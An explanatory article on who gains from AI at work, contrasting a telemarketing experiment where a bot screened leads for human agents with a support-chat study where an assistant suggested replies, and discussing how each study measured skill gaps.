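# Who gains from AI at work: how the split of work between AI and people affects experts and novices

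## The question of who gains, and two ways of putting AI into a job

Since the early 2020s, many companies have given their employees AI tools, and economists have found that output usually rises. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, puts the typical gain in real workplaces at 15 to 30 percent. The same average could come from beginners catching up with veterans or from the best workers pulling further ahead, and a manager deciding whom to hire or train would want to know which.

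Two well-known workplace studies give opposite answers about who gains most from AI. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied a telemarketing company where a chatbot found interested customers and human agents made the sale. The stronger agents gained most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied technical support agents who saw suggested replies while they chatted with customers. The weakest and newest agents gained most. The two jobs are fairly similar, since both involve talking to customers all day, by phone in telemarketing and by typed chat in technical support.

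Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think the contradiction is only apparent. They attribute the difference to the integration structure, which is how work is split between AI and people, including who does which stage, when, and who decides. They summarize this as "division of labor benefits experts; real-time side-by-side assistance benefits novices". In their longer, more cautious version, AI that does the front-end work and passes on the harder part "tends to" favour skilled workers, while AI that works alongside people "can" support weaker ones by lightening their mental load and guiding their decisions. Task complexity, the usual rival explanation, doesn't separate the two cases, because the researchers score both jobs as simple in their review. The same five researchers repeat the idea in a briefing for the International Labour Organization, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and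 work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), where they write that productivity effects depend on the type of task and the structure of AI integration.

### One sales call, split two ways

Suppose Maria sells credit cards by phone at a call centre. She starts the day with a list of 100 numbers. Most of the people on it won't pick up or will hang up at once, and perhaps ten will hear her out.

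In a sequential division of labour, AI completes one stage of a task and hands the rest to a person. A bot dials the 100 numbers, reads out the opening script, asks whether the customer might want a card, and transfers the ten who show interest to Maria. She does all of the persuading without the bot's help. This is close to the arrangement in the telemarketing study. *From Mundane to Creative*, Luo, Jia and colleagues' own short account of that experiment, describes finding leads as "a well codified activity" that an established chatbot could already perform.

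In side-by-side assistance, AI offers suggestions while a person does the task and decides which suggestions to use. Maria now dials all 100 numbers and has every conversation herself. Software monitors the call, and when a customer complains about the annual fee, a possible answer appears on her screen. She can read it out, reword it or ignore it. Her adherence is the share of suggestions she uses. The support agents worked this way in typed chats. Only the agent saw the AI's output, and the agent remained responsible for the conversation.

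The bot changes which calls reach Maria, and then leaves her on her own with them. The on-screen suggestions leave her calls as they were and change what she has to work with on each one. Her power to overrule the AI differs too. She can reject a bad suggestion, but she can't rescue a promising customer whom the bot dropped by mistake, because she doesn't know that the customer exists. (A call centre could also do both, with a bot that screens the calls and then prompts her during the ones it transfers.)

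### What counts as narrowing a gap

A tool is skill-equalising if it narrows the performance gap between stronger and weaker workers in the same job, and skill-amplifying if it widens that gap. Skill here means how well a worker did the job before AI arrived, which each study measures differently. A novice is a worker with little time in the job. Many novices are also weak performers, but a quick learner can outdo a colleague with years of practice, so the terms "experts" and "novices" in the short form of the claim conflate skill with experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues separate the two by estimating the effect by past performance while holding time in the job fixed, then by time in the job while holding past performance fixed. They find the equalising pattern both ways.

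Findings that AI narrows gaps between workers surprised economists because computers had mostly widened them. Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997), in *Computing Inequality*, estimated that the spread of computers might explain 30 to 50 percent of the faster growth in relative demand for more-skilled workers since 1970, an effect economists call skill-biased technological change. Conventional software needs explicit rules, so it took over routine work such as bookkeeping and raised the demand for people who could program or analyse data. A system that learns from examples can pick up know-how that nobody has written down and offer it to people who lack it. For this reason, Brynjolfsson and Li (2024), in *The Economics of Generative AI*, suggest that the technology could particularly help workers at the lower or middle levels of skill. According to Michigan Public's *What America's top economists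 are saying about AI and inequality* (2025), the early results excited the labour economist David Autor, though newer evidence was already mixed. The comparison with the computer era is also inexact, because much of the older research sorted workers by education, while AI studies mostly compare people within one firm or occupation. Hiring has already removed much of the difference in schooling within those groups, as *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, a 2026 online experiment with 1,174 adults, points out. A tool could therefore narrow the gap between agents in one call centre without narrowing the gap between graduates and everyone else.

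Whether a gap has narrowed can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose that AI raises the weaker of two agents from 2 card sales a day to 3, and the stronger from 10 to 12. The stronger agent used to sell five times as many cards and now sells four times as many, but the difference between them has grown from 8 cards a day to 9.

| | Before AI | With AI | Gain in cards | Gain in percent |
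| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker agent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Stronger agent | 10 | 12 | 2 | 20% |
| Gap in cards | 8 | 9 | | |
| Weaker agent's sales as a share of the stronger agent's | 20% | 25% | | |

In percentage terms the tool is equalising, and in cards sold it is amplifying. Both descriptions are correct. More generally, let $w$ and $s$ be the weaker and stronger agents' output before AI, and let $a$ and $b$ be their gains. The absolute gap grows when $b > a$. The percentage gap shrinks when $a/w > b/s$. Both happen together whenever

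$$a < b < a \cdot \frac{s}{w}$$

so here any gain for the stronger agent between 1 and 5 cards would produce the same disagreement. The further apart the two agents start, the wider this range becomes.

The two measures can disagree only when both agents gain or both lose. In the support study, the gap narrowed on both measures because the weakest fifth of agents resolved 0.5 more chats per hour, a gain of 36 percent, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. Other studies report gaps in standard deviations, an absolute measure based on how widely scores spread around their average. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, for example, AI raised the writing scores of less educated participants by 0.382 standard deviations more than those of more educated participants, which narrowed the absolute gap without closing it.

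### How the studies estimate an effect

The cleanest design is a randomised field experiment, in which researchers randomly choose who gets the AI in a real workplace with real customers. The groups with and without the tool then differ at the outset only by luck. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their later results comes from the tool. Researchers can randomly choose the workers who get the AI or the customers it handles, but they can't randomly assign skill. When a study finds that weak agents gained more than strong ones, skill may not be the reason, because the two groups may also differ in motivation or in the shifts they work.

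Many firms won't leave access to a coin toss, or can't train everyone at once. They bring the tool in by stages, and this staggered rollout gives researchers something to work with. The method is difference-in-differences: take the change among agents who have just received the tool, and subtract the change over the same months among agents who are still waiting. Say the first group goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved chats per hour, while the waiting group goes from 2.0 to 2.2 because the busy season has ended. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 chats per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do this for thousands of agents at once with the regression

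$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the output of agent $i$ in month $t$. The term $\delta_t$ accounts for changes that affected all agents that month, $\alpha_i$ accounts for the agent's usual output, $X_{it}$ is time in the job, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the remaining noise. $AI_{it}$ changes from 0 to 1 when the agent gets the assistant, so $\beta$ is the assistant's effect on output.

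With all the controls in place, $\beta$ is 0.30 chats per hour, a gain of 15 percent. The uncorrected difference is 0.8, since agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 chats per hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Part of that difference exists because the first group had already averaged 2.0 before the assistant arrived, and its members gained experience over the months.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. It corrects for a fixed gap between them but not for one that would have grown anyway, and managers at this firm chose which agents got the assistant and when. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the support study among randomised trials, but only a pilot with about 50 workers used random assignment, and nearly all of the evidence comes from the staggered rollout.

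Workers who are given a tool may not use it. The effect of access (intention to treat) is the average effect of being given the tool, whether or not a worker uses it. The effect of use (the local average treatment effect) is the estimated effect on workers who used the tool because they were given it. If half of the workers with access use an assistant, nobody else can, and access raises average output by 5 percent, then the effect of use is 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 percent. This calculation works only if access has no effect on workers who don't use the tool.

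Whether we measure the effect of access or of use can change the answer about who gains. Suppose that using the assistant raises any agent's output by 10 percent, but 80 percent of weak agents use it and only 40 percent of strong ones do. Access then raises output by 8 percent among the weak and 4 percent among the strong. It narrows the gap in percentage terms, even though the assistant works equally well for everyone who uses it.

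Comparing AI users with non-users can mislead, because people who take up a tool often differ from those who don't in ways that affect their results anyway. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studies people who chose when to seek AI feedback, and finds that the feedback had no average causal effect on their performance after accounting for that choice.

The last problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for unusually high or low scores to score nearer the average next time. An agent who has a terrible September, perhaps after a run of angry customers, lands in the bottom group and then improves in October with or without AI. Agents who had a lucky September slip back. On a chart, this looks much like the effect of a tool that equalises skill, so the error favours the view that AI narrows skill gaps. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a study of radiologists,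 describes how this can happen when the same unassisted assessment is used both to measure a doctor's ability and as the starting point for measuring improvement. One unusually poor assessment then makes the doctor look less able and the improvement look larger. The study avoids this by measuring ability on other patients' cases.

A randomised control group also deals with regression to the mean, because weak agents without AI improve too, and the comparison subtracts that improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no such group for most of their data. They averaged each agent's performance ranking over three months, so that a single bad month would count for less, and then tracked the output of the top third of agents after the assistant arrived. Regression to the mean would have lowered these agents' output, but it kept rising.

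## Telemarketing: a chatbot finds the leads and people make the sale

The half of the claim that concerns experts rests mainly on one experiment. Jia and colleagues ran it at a telemarketing company whose agents phoned people and tried to get them to apply for a credit card. The agents' work already had two stages, according to RealKM's *Using AI to augment creativity* (2024), a summary for knowledge management professionals. An agent first followed a script to give general information and find out whether the customer was interested. Customers who wanted to hear more counted as leads, even though they hadn't promised to buy anything. The agent then asked the leads what they needed and tried to persuade them to apply.

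In the experiment, a voice bot took over the first stage for some customers, talking with each for two or three minutes. Of these customers, only the leads then spoke to a person.

About half of the customers became leads, according to RealKM, compared with the ten in 100 who would hear Maria out in her example. That share also seems high given what Xueming Luo, one of the researchers, said in a Temple University news article (2025), which is that 90 percent of people who get a cold call say they aren't interested. Perhaps many people agreed to hear more and refused later, or perhaps the company had an unusually good list. The difference matters for the agents because a chatbot that screens out half of the customers changes their working day less than one that screens out nine in ten.

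### What kind of AI the bot was

The bot was probably not generative AI. RealKM describes a system that combined speech recognition with BERT, a language model that helps software interpret sentences but doesn't normally write replies. Its developers had trained it on terabytes of data from telemarketing calls. Luo and colleagues write that it was meant to follow clear scripts, not hold unscripted sales conversations. The dates also suggest that it wasn't generative. *AI Assistance, Employee Creativity, and Job Performance* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2021) presented results from a telemarketing experiment of the same design in June 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

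Commercial sales bots of that period could be simpler than they sounded. Sixth Tone's *How AI-Powered Voice Bots Flooded China’s Telemarketing Industry* describes companies that drew up a large flowchart of possible customer responses, wrote an answer for each one, and had people record the answers. (The article is about other companies' bots, so it shows only what was normal in the trade.)

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues nonetheless count the experiment among their evidence on generative AI. The type of AI may not matter much for how to split the work, as long as the bot could do the first stage. But it did determine when the bot handed over to a person, since a scripted bot has to stop where its script ends. A company with a current model could also let it answer customers' questions and try to persuade them to take the card. The experiment provides little evidence on which sales agents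 would gain from that later handover.

The arrangement may also have depended on customers not knowing that a bot had called them. Nearly 97 percent couldn't tell, according to RealKM. In *Machines vs. Humans*, a separate field experiment with more than 6,200 customers, undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers in highly structured sales calls, and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start that the caller was a bot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7 percent. Those bots handled the whole sale, so the figure doesn't directly apply to a bot that only screens customers. Still, a law requiring disclosure could easily reduce the number of leads that the human agents depend on.

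### Random customers, 40 agents

Jia and colleagues randomly assigned 3,144 prospective customers to AI-assisted or all-human teams. The 40 agents in these teams came from the top and bottom thirds of the company's performers, and 20 of them worked with the bot. If the two tiers were equal in size, about ten strong agents and ten weak agents worked with the bot, and about the same number of each worked without it.

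The random assignment of customers makes the comparison credible. The 2021 abstract describes the firm as having "randomly assigned AI assistance", which suggests that it also chose at random which agents got the bot. Shorter accounts by the same researchers explicitly describe only the random assignment of customers. This matters because, if managers chose the agents, they could have given the bot to the more motivated half of each tier, and randomizing customers wouldn't correct for that.

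The number of customers makes the experiment look larger than it is. Each agent served about 79 of them, and all 79 dealt with the same agent's talent and manner. When some agents have the bot and others don't, the usual correction is to divide the number of customers by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of customers per agent and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between agents. With $m = 79$ and an invented but modest $\rho$ of 0.05, the divisor is 4.9. The 3,144 customers then carry about as much information as 640 unrelated ones.

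The comparison between strong and weak agents is even less precise. It subtracts the bot's effect in one half of the sample from its effect in the other half, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect. With about ten agents per group, one exceptional salesperson could noticeably change the result.

The control group largely corrects for regression to the mean. But some agents in the bottom third had probably just had a bad spell, and grouping them with weak agents would tend to hide a difference between the two tiers.

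### An answer that isn't in the script

Jia and colleagues mainly studied creativity, which they define as finding useful and novel solutions to customer problems. They measured it by how often agents successfully answered customer questions that fell outside the chatbot's training. Suppose a customer asks Maria, "Can I keep the card's travel insurance if I move abroad in March?" If the script has no reply and Maria's answer satisfies the customer, she must have come up with it herself.

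This is a sensible way to measure something as vague as creativity, but it captures other things too. An agent who has sold cards for ten years may know the answer from having heard the question before. It is also unclear whose training defines the questions. The researchers' university brief refers to the chatbot's training, while RealKM refers to the agents' training. If the agents' handbook covered a question that the chatbot's script didn't, an agent could answer it from memory, without much creativity.

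On average, agents with the bot answered 2.33 times as many of these untrained questions as agents without it. What this shows depends on whether the figure compares counts or rates. Suppose Maria normally gets 20 untrained questions a day and answers 8. If the bot fills her day with interested customers who ask 40, and she answers 16, her count has doubled, but her success rate is still 40 percent and she is no more creative. The brief defines the measure as a share of questions, which would rule this out, but reports the result as a number of questions.

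### Sales per customer, per lead and per hour

Sales nearly doubled as well. RealKM puts this as customers of AI-assisted agents being almost twice as likely to buy, which sounds like a figure per customer. The choice of denominator makes an unusually large difference in this study. Let $\ell$ be the share of customers who become leads, and $p$ the share of leads who buy. Then

$$\text{sales per customer} = \ell p, \qquad \text{sales per lead} = p$$

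About half of the customers became leads, so sales per lead are about twice sales per customer. Comparing sales per lead for the bot's leads with sales per customer for the all-human teams would therefore show a doubling even if the bot had not led to any extra card sales.

The researchers probably didn't make that comparison. MSI's *How and When Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2024), a summary of a webinar that Luo gave, describes the relevant hypothesis as comparing employees working with the AI to employees working alone. That suggests the researchers counted everyone the team was given, including those the bot screened out. If so, the gain is real, and employees working with the AI got nearly twice as many people to take a card, out of the same number of similar customers, as employees working alone.

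It could still have come from either stage. The bot may have found more leads than people did (a higher $\ell$), or the agents may have persuaded more of the leads they got (a higher $p$). Only a higher $p$ would show that the agents had improved.

Neither figure is a rate per hour, although saving time is the most obvious reason to use a bot. Suppose that screening takes an agent 2.5 minutes per customer, half of the customers become leads, and persuading a lead takes 10 minutes. Each customer then takes an average of 2.5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 minutes of the agent's time without the bot and 5 minutes with it. With the bot, the agent handles 50 percent more customers an hour and sells 50 percent more cards, even without becoming more persuasive. This time saving would raise strong and weak agents' sales by the same percentage, so counting sales per hour could make the bot look less favourable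 to experts than counting them per customer does.

### How much more the strong agents gained

Strong agents answered 2.8 times as many questions outside their training with the bot as without it, according to RealKM. The published abstract describes the effect on creativity as "much more pronounced" for higher-skilled employees. Neither the abstract nor the university's briefs include a figure for the weak agents alone, or standard errors for either group.

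The two ratios do put some limits on what happened to the weak agents. Let $k$ be the number of untrained questions that a strong agent answers without the bot for each one that a weak agent answers. If the two tiers served equally many customers, and 2.33 is the plain ratio of the averages, then the ratio for weak agents is

$$r = 2.33\,(1 + k) - 2.8\,k$$

| Strong agents' answers without the bot, relative to weak agents' | Implied ratio for weak agents | Change for weak agents |
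| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ($k = 1$) | 1.86 | 86% more |
| Twice as many ($k = 2$) | 1.39 | 39% more |
| Three times as many ($k = 3$) | 0.92 | 8% fewer |

The weak agents may have nearly doubled their creative answers, or they may have gained nothing. In either case, the gap widened both in percentage terms and in the number of answers, because the strong agents started with at least as many creative answers and then increased them at a faster rate. If the estimates are right, the bot was skill-amplifying for this outcome on either measure. The size of the difference is less certain, because there were only 40 agents and these accounts give no margin of error.

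The evidence on sales by tier is less clear. Luo and colleagues write that all groups of agents performed better in their sales calls with AI. Later in the article, they write that the arrangement increased performance "only for some", and that the sales data matched weaker agents' complaints of less success with leads. Both could be true if weak agents sold to more of their customers overall but to fewer of their leads, though Luo and colleagues don't state this explicitly.

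In the 2021 abstract, Jia and colleagues reported that AI assistance raised creativity only for top employees serving difficult customers, and efficiency only for bottom employees serving easy ones. Job performance improved in both cases. If so, bottom employees gained too, by getting through easy leads faster, and the gap between top and bottom employees might have narrowed at a company whose leads were mostly easy. The 2024 abstract doesn't include the split by customer. One reason for caution about the 2021 result is that dividing 3,144 customers by employee skill, AI assistance and customer difficulty leaves fewer than 400 per group on average.

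According to Luo and colleagues, low-skilled agents told interviewers that they completed their work more slowly with AI. The review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports that these agents were slower, but it seems safer to treat the slowdown as the agents' impression, because it comes from interviews and the 2021 abstract reports that weak agents became more efficient with easy customers.

### Did creativity cause the extra sales?

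Jia and colleagues attribute the whole sales gain to creativity. The university brief describes the increase as "fully explained" by better creative problem-solving. Claims like this normally come from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{total effect on sales} = \text{direct effect} + a \times b$$

Here $a$ is the bot's effect on creativity, and $b$ is the relation between creativity and sales among agents or customers in the same situation. If the direct effect is close to zero once creativity is included, researchers say that creativity explains the total effect.

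The lottery supports the total effect and, with some care about how leads enter the count, $a$. It doesn't support $b$, because nobody randomly assigned creative answers. A customer who already wants the card will stay on the line, ask more questions and be easily satisfied with the replies. The result is a high creativity score and a sale, even if the answers changed nothing. If the bot found more such customers, or passed them on in a better mood, the calculation would count sales produced by the bot's screening as an effect of the agent's creativity.

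A direct effect of zero is also a little surprising. It would mean that finding more leads or sounding less tired on the phone increased card sales only by improving the answers to unscripted questions. Creativity could well explain some of the extra sales, but the experiment can't show that it explains all of them.

### What the agents said about their new job

To find out why skill made a difference, the researchers interviewed 28 agents for roughly 70 minutes each. The agents described finding leads as hard labour, with much of the day spent on failed connections, hang-ups and very short exchanges. With the bot, nearly every call became a real conversation. More skilled and less skilled agents alike thought that the work had become harder and that more contact with customers could help them write better scripts.

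The strong agents said they used the time and energy they had saved to work out new replies for awkward situations, and they reported better moods and more enthusiasm. The weak agents said they couldn't find better answers even with the extra time, and customers who were serious enough to push back made them feel nervous and demoralised. According to Temple University's *Boosting Employee Creativity With AI* (2025), the weak agents also reported a stronger sense of defeat and worried that their jobs would become obsolete.

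Jia and colleagues propose that screening removes the casual contacts and leaves agents with a denser run of demanding conversations. Experts have the skill to learn from these, they suggest, while weaker agents mostly get worn out. This is plausible, and the MSI summary lists the prediction about skill among the study's hypotheses. But the interviews are people's recollections, and agents whose sales are rising have reason to remember the change fondly. The experiment varied whether a bot did the screening, but it didn't separately vary how dense the calls were, how the agents felt or whether they wrote new scripts.

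It is also unclear why the leads seemed harder, since agents without the bot had to persuade the leads they found too. If the bot chose the same people an agent would have chosen, no lead was harder than before, and only the easy stretches between leads had gone. RealKM says in one passage that the bot leaves agents with customers who are easier to serve, and in another that every call takes more effort. Both can be true, because a person who has agreed to hear about a credit card is a better prospect than a random name on a list but takes far more work than someone who hangs up.

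So a weak agent could do worse with each lead for at least three reasons. The simplest is fatigue, because the hang-ups had also given agents a rest. The bot may also have transferred people whom a weak agent would have let go at the first sign of resistance. Or customers may have lost patience when a second voice came on the line. The interviews fit the first explanation best, though they don't rule out the others. The cause matters because short breaks between calls would help with fatigue but not with the other two problems.

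Despite the weak agents' unhappiness, both groups strongly supported the company's decision to adopt AI, according to *Unleashing Employee Creativity*, a talk based on an earlier version of the paper. Luo and colleagues attribute this support to the agents' pride in working for a technologically advanced firm and their feeling that the company recognised their skills. All of the agents saw that AI might eventually replace them.

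### Remedies

Luo and colleagues call it a "double loss" that the weaker agents lack sales skills and also have a worse time working with the bot. They recommend training these agents in sales and product knowledge, rewarding people who use the AI well, and holding regular sessions where strong agents share the scripts they have invented. The weaker agents had asked for much the same. Luo has also urged companies to explain what the AI is for because lower-skilled workers, he said in a webinar covered by Knowledge at Wharton, "always feel threatened" by technology that might lead to layoffs.

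The experiment tested none of these remedies, so their effect on the gap is a guess. Some of the same researchers have tested AI coaching for sales agents separately. Another option, based on simulations described in the 2021 abstract, is to match AI assistance with the right employees and customers. If that meant sending difficult leads to strong agents and easy ones to weak agents, it could raise the company's sales and make the work less miserable for weak agents, but they would get no practice with difficult customers, which they need more than the strong agents do.

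The strong agents' new scripts could go to the bot or to the weak agents. Most of the strong agents wanted the bot to do more, and wanted to add their scripts to its knowledge bank so that it could handle more of the conversation before handing over to a person. Many of the weak agents wanted the bot to stay as it was, because they expected a more capable bot to leave them with even harder calls. They did think they could use the scripts themselves, which would give them something better to say without changing the calls they get.

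## Technical support: an assistant suggests replies during the chat

The weaker telemarketing agents wanted their best colleagues' scripts without any change in the calls they got. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant that gave support agents something close to that. It learned from chats that strong agents had handled, and it suggested replies to everyone who had access. It didn't change which customers each agent got, because the company gave each new chat to whichever agent was free.

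The customers were American small-business owners who needed help with their business software. Half of the chats were about payroll and taxes or account access. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, some for the software company itself and others for outsourcing firms. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before offering a solution, which took a few minutes longer but kept them from solving the wrong problem. This is hard to teach in weekly coaching sessions, where managers reviewed only a few chats and often just told the agent to work faster.

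### How the assistant worked

The assistant's developer built it on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. The developer trained the model further on support chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. Chats by top-performing agents counted for more. Another round of training favoured replies that showed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

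Suppose Ana works in Cebu City, and a bakery owner writes to her that his payroll won't go through. The assistant might show her a reassuring opening line and a link to the company's internal page on payroll errors. Ana can ignore both. If the model has too little training data on a topic, Ana gets no suggestion and has to answer without help. Even when the system was working normally, 30 to 40 percent of chats had no suggestions.

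### Who got it, and when

The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021. Only 1,636 of these agents ever had the assistant, and most of them got it in the autumn of 2020 or the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online class taught by one of only two people, and the company had paid for a limited number of places. Managers assigned agents to classes and tried to send members of the same team at different times so that customers wouldn't have to wait. On the average team, 5 percent of agents had the assistant in October 2020 and 70 percent had it in January 2021. For several months, some agents had the assistant while colleagues in the same office did the same job without it.

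The main estimate uses only about 2,160 agents, fewer than the headline number, partly because the subcontractors didn't always record which problems agents had solved. The researchers needed this information to calculate resolved chats per hour.

The randomised pilot in August 2020 could have provided the cleanest evidence, but the researchers couldn't find out which agents were in its control group, so they compared the 22 pilot agents who got the assistant with all the agents who didn't yet have it. The estimated gain was 0.20 resolved chats per hour, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.17 either way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this similar to their main result, but the true gain could also be close to zero. Twenty-two agents are also too few to divide by skill, so the evidence on who gained most comes entirely from the staggered rollout.

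### Faster chats of about the same quality

Agents resolved 0.30 more chats per hour on average, a 15 percent gain that came mostly from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled 0.37 more per hour, partly because they could work on several at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from about 82 percent, which could be due to chance. Customer satisfaction stayed about the same.

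The estimated gain depends on the method. The standard difference-in-differences regression sometimes compares agents who are just getting the assistant with agents who already have it. This can distort the result if the assistant's effect grows over time or differs between early and late adopters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried four newer methods that deal with this problem. The estimates ranged from 0.22 to 0.58 chats per hour, or roughly 11 to 29 percent, and all four were clearly above zero. The 15 percent figure is best read as one reasonable estimate within that range.

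### Gains by skill and by time in the job

The researchers measured skill by ranking each agent against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, then averaging the rankings. The table shows the gains by skill and, separately, by time in the job.

| Skill before the assistant | Extra chats resolved per hour | Time in the job when it arrived | Extra chats resolved per hour |
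| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The three middle skill groups gained about the same amount. Most of the equalising pattern comes from the least skilled agents, who gained a lot, and the most skilled, who didn't gain. Gains by time in the job followed the same pattern. The company considered agents with more than six months in the job "very experienced", yet those with 7 to 12 months still gained 0.34 chats per hour. Side-by-side assistance at this firm therefore benefited more than just novices, since nearly everyone gained except the very best agents and the longest-serving ones.

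The figure for the newest agents is probably the least reliable, since they had worked for less than a month before getting the assistant and left little earlier output to compare with. (In a version from November 2023, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14 percent and the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34 percent.)

For the top fifth of agents, the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.14 chats per hour. The share of problems they solved and their satisfaction scores also fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's replies may have distracted these agents, or led them to send an easy reply when they could have written a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised test at the shopping site Taobao, also found that quality fell among top performers.

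The assistant seems to have made the job more pleasant too. The tone of customers' messages, which a language model rated from −1 to 1, improved by 0.18 points, or half a standard deviation. Customers were about a quarter less likely to ask for a manager. Tone improved most for agents in the lower and lower-middle parts of the skill range, whereas the telemarketing bot had left weaker agents feeling nervous and demoralised.

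Agents with less than six months in the job were about 40 percent less likely to leave if they had the assistant. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the others, because an agent leaves only once, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person before and after getting the assistant. Managers may also have given the assistant to people they expected to stay.

### Two months with the assistant, six without

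New agents started out resolving about 1.8 chats per hour, with or without the assistant. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 chats per hour in two months and passed 3 after five months, while those who never got it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. On several measures, agents with two months' experience and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

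A third group of agents started without the assistant and got it in their fifth month. They improved at the usual slow rate until then, and afterwards as fast as the agents who had it from the start. This makes it less likely that those agents improved faster simply because they were better recruits.

Turnover complicates the comparison because each curve includes only the agents who had not yet left. If the assistant kept struggling agents from quitting, their results would have lowered the average of the group that had it, and the comparison would understate the benefit. The comparison could also overstate the benefit, if managers gave the assistant to promising recruits.

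The curves measure agents' output while they had the assistant, not what they knew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, citing research in which people who followed GPS directions learned less about the area than people who used a map. A driver can reach an unfamiliar address with GPS and still be unable to find it without help.

### Learning or reliance?

When the assistant goes down, Ana will keep most of her improvement if she has learned to diagnose payroll problems, but she will lose it if she has been copying the assistant's replies. Most of the evidence on how the assistant helped comes from periods when it was running, so it doesn't distinguish learning from copying.

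Agents used 38 percent of the suggestions on average, counting replies they copied and replies they typed in very similar words. Agents at every skill level used about the same share. Those with more than a year in the job started lower, at 30 percent, than those with less than three months, at 37 percent, but the groups converged within five months. Weak agents gained more overall without using many more of the suggestions, so they seem to have gained more from each one they used.

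The 20% of agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained 0.43 resolved chats per hour, about twice the 0.21 gained by the 20% who followed the fewest. But agents chose how many suggestions to follow, and those whose chats suited the assistant may have followed more for that reason. Early sceptics also followed more suggestions over time, perhaps because they found them useful or had become used to them.

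The English in the agents' messages also improved. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to score the messages from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how much they sounded like a native speaker of American English. Both scores rose by about a quarter of a point, which is a large change because the middle half of the scores had been between about 4.3 and 4.7. The rise was larger for agents in the Philippines than for those in the United States. However, pasting in a fluent sentence can raise an agent's score even if the agent's own writing hasn't improved.

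Weak agents also began to write more like strong ones. To measure this, the researchers turned each conversation into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The questions "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?" score 0.68. The text of agents in the top and bottom fifths had an average similarity of 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 with it. The weak agents had changed their writing more, which suggests that the similarity rose mainly because they began to write more like the strong agents.

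Still, both groups in the second comparison had the assistant, and agents who copy from the same source will sound alike even if they have learned nothing. A better test would compare what weak agents wrote during outages with what strong agents wrote before they had the assistant.

The results by topic are more informative about why less experienced agents gained more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini sort the chats by topic, then measured how much the assistant shortened them. For the most common topics, which made up half of all chats, the reduction was 10.7 percent. It was 13.6 percent for moderately rare topics and 11.8 percent for the rarest. The researchers argue that the assistant helped less with common problems because agents already knew how to solve them, and less with the rarest because the model had seen too few examples. However, the difference between moderately rare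 topics and the rarest is small enough that it could be due to chance. The topic labels are also rough. When three people sorted a sample of 100 chats, all three chose the same topic for only 30.

The pattern is clearer when comparing topics by how often each agent had dealt with them, holding constant how common the topics were overall. Chats became 14 percent shorter on an agent's least familiar topics and 10 percent shorter on the most familiar ones. Nearly everything is unfamiliar to a new agent, so this difference could explain much of the advantage for novices. The difference is consistent with agents learning, but also with agents looking up the answer afresh every time.

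### What happened when the assistant crashed

Outages offer a more direct test. On the morning of 10 September 2020, for example, a software engineer ran a load test that crashed the system, and almost no chats had suggestions. Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours and often affected only some of the agents working at the time, depending on when they had logged in or which server they used.

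Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared chats during outages of the assistant with chats from before agents had it. They measured chat length because they had only monthly figures for problems solved. Chats during outages were still 15 to 25 percent shorter, and the improvement was larger the longer agents had had the assistant. Agents who had followed many of the early suggestions got faster, but the researchers found no such improvement among those who had ignored most of them. This is roughly the pattern to expect if agents learned by trying out suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

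The week-by-week estimates in the appendix are much less consistent. In the first six weeks after agents got the assistant, none of the changes during outages is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Over the next six weeks, chats were about 3 to 9 minutes shorter. Among agents who had followed few suggestions, the estimates range from 9 minutes longer to 9 minutes shorter.

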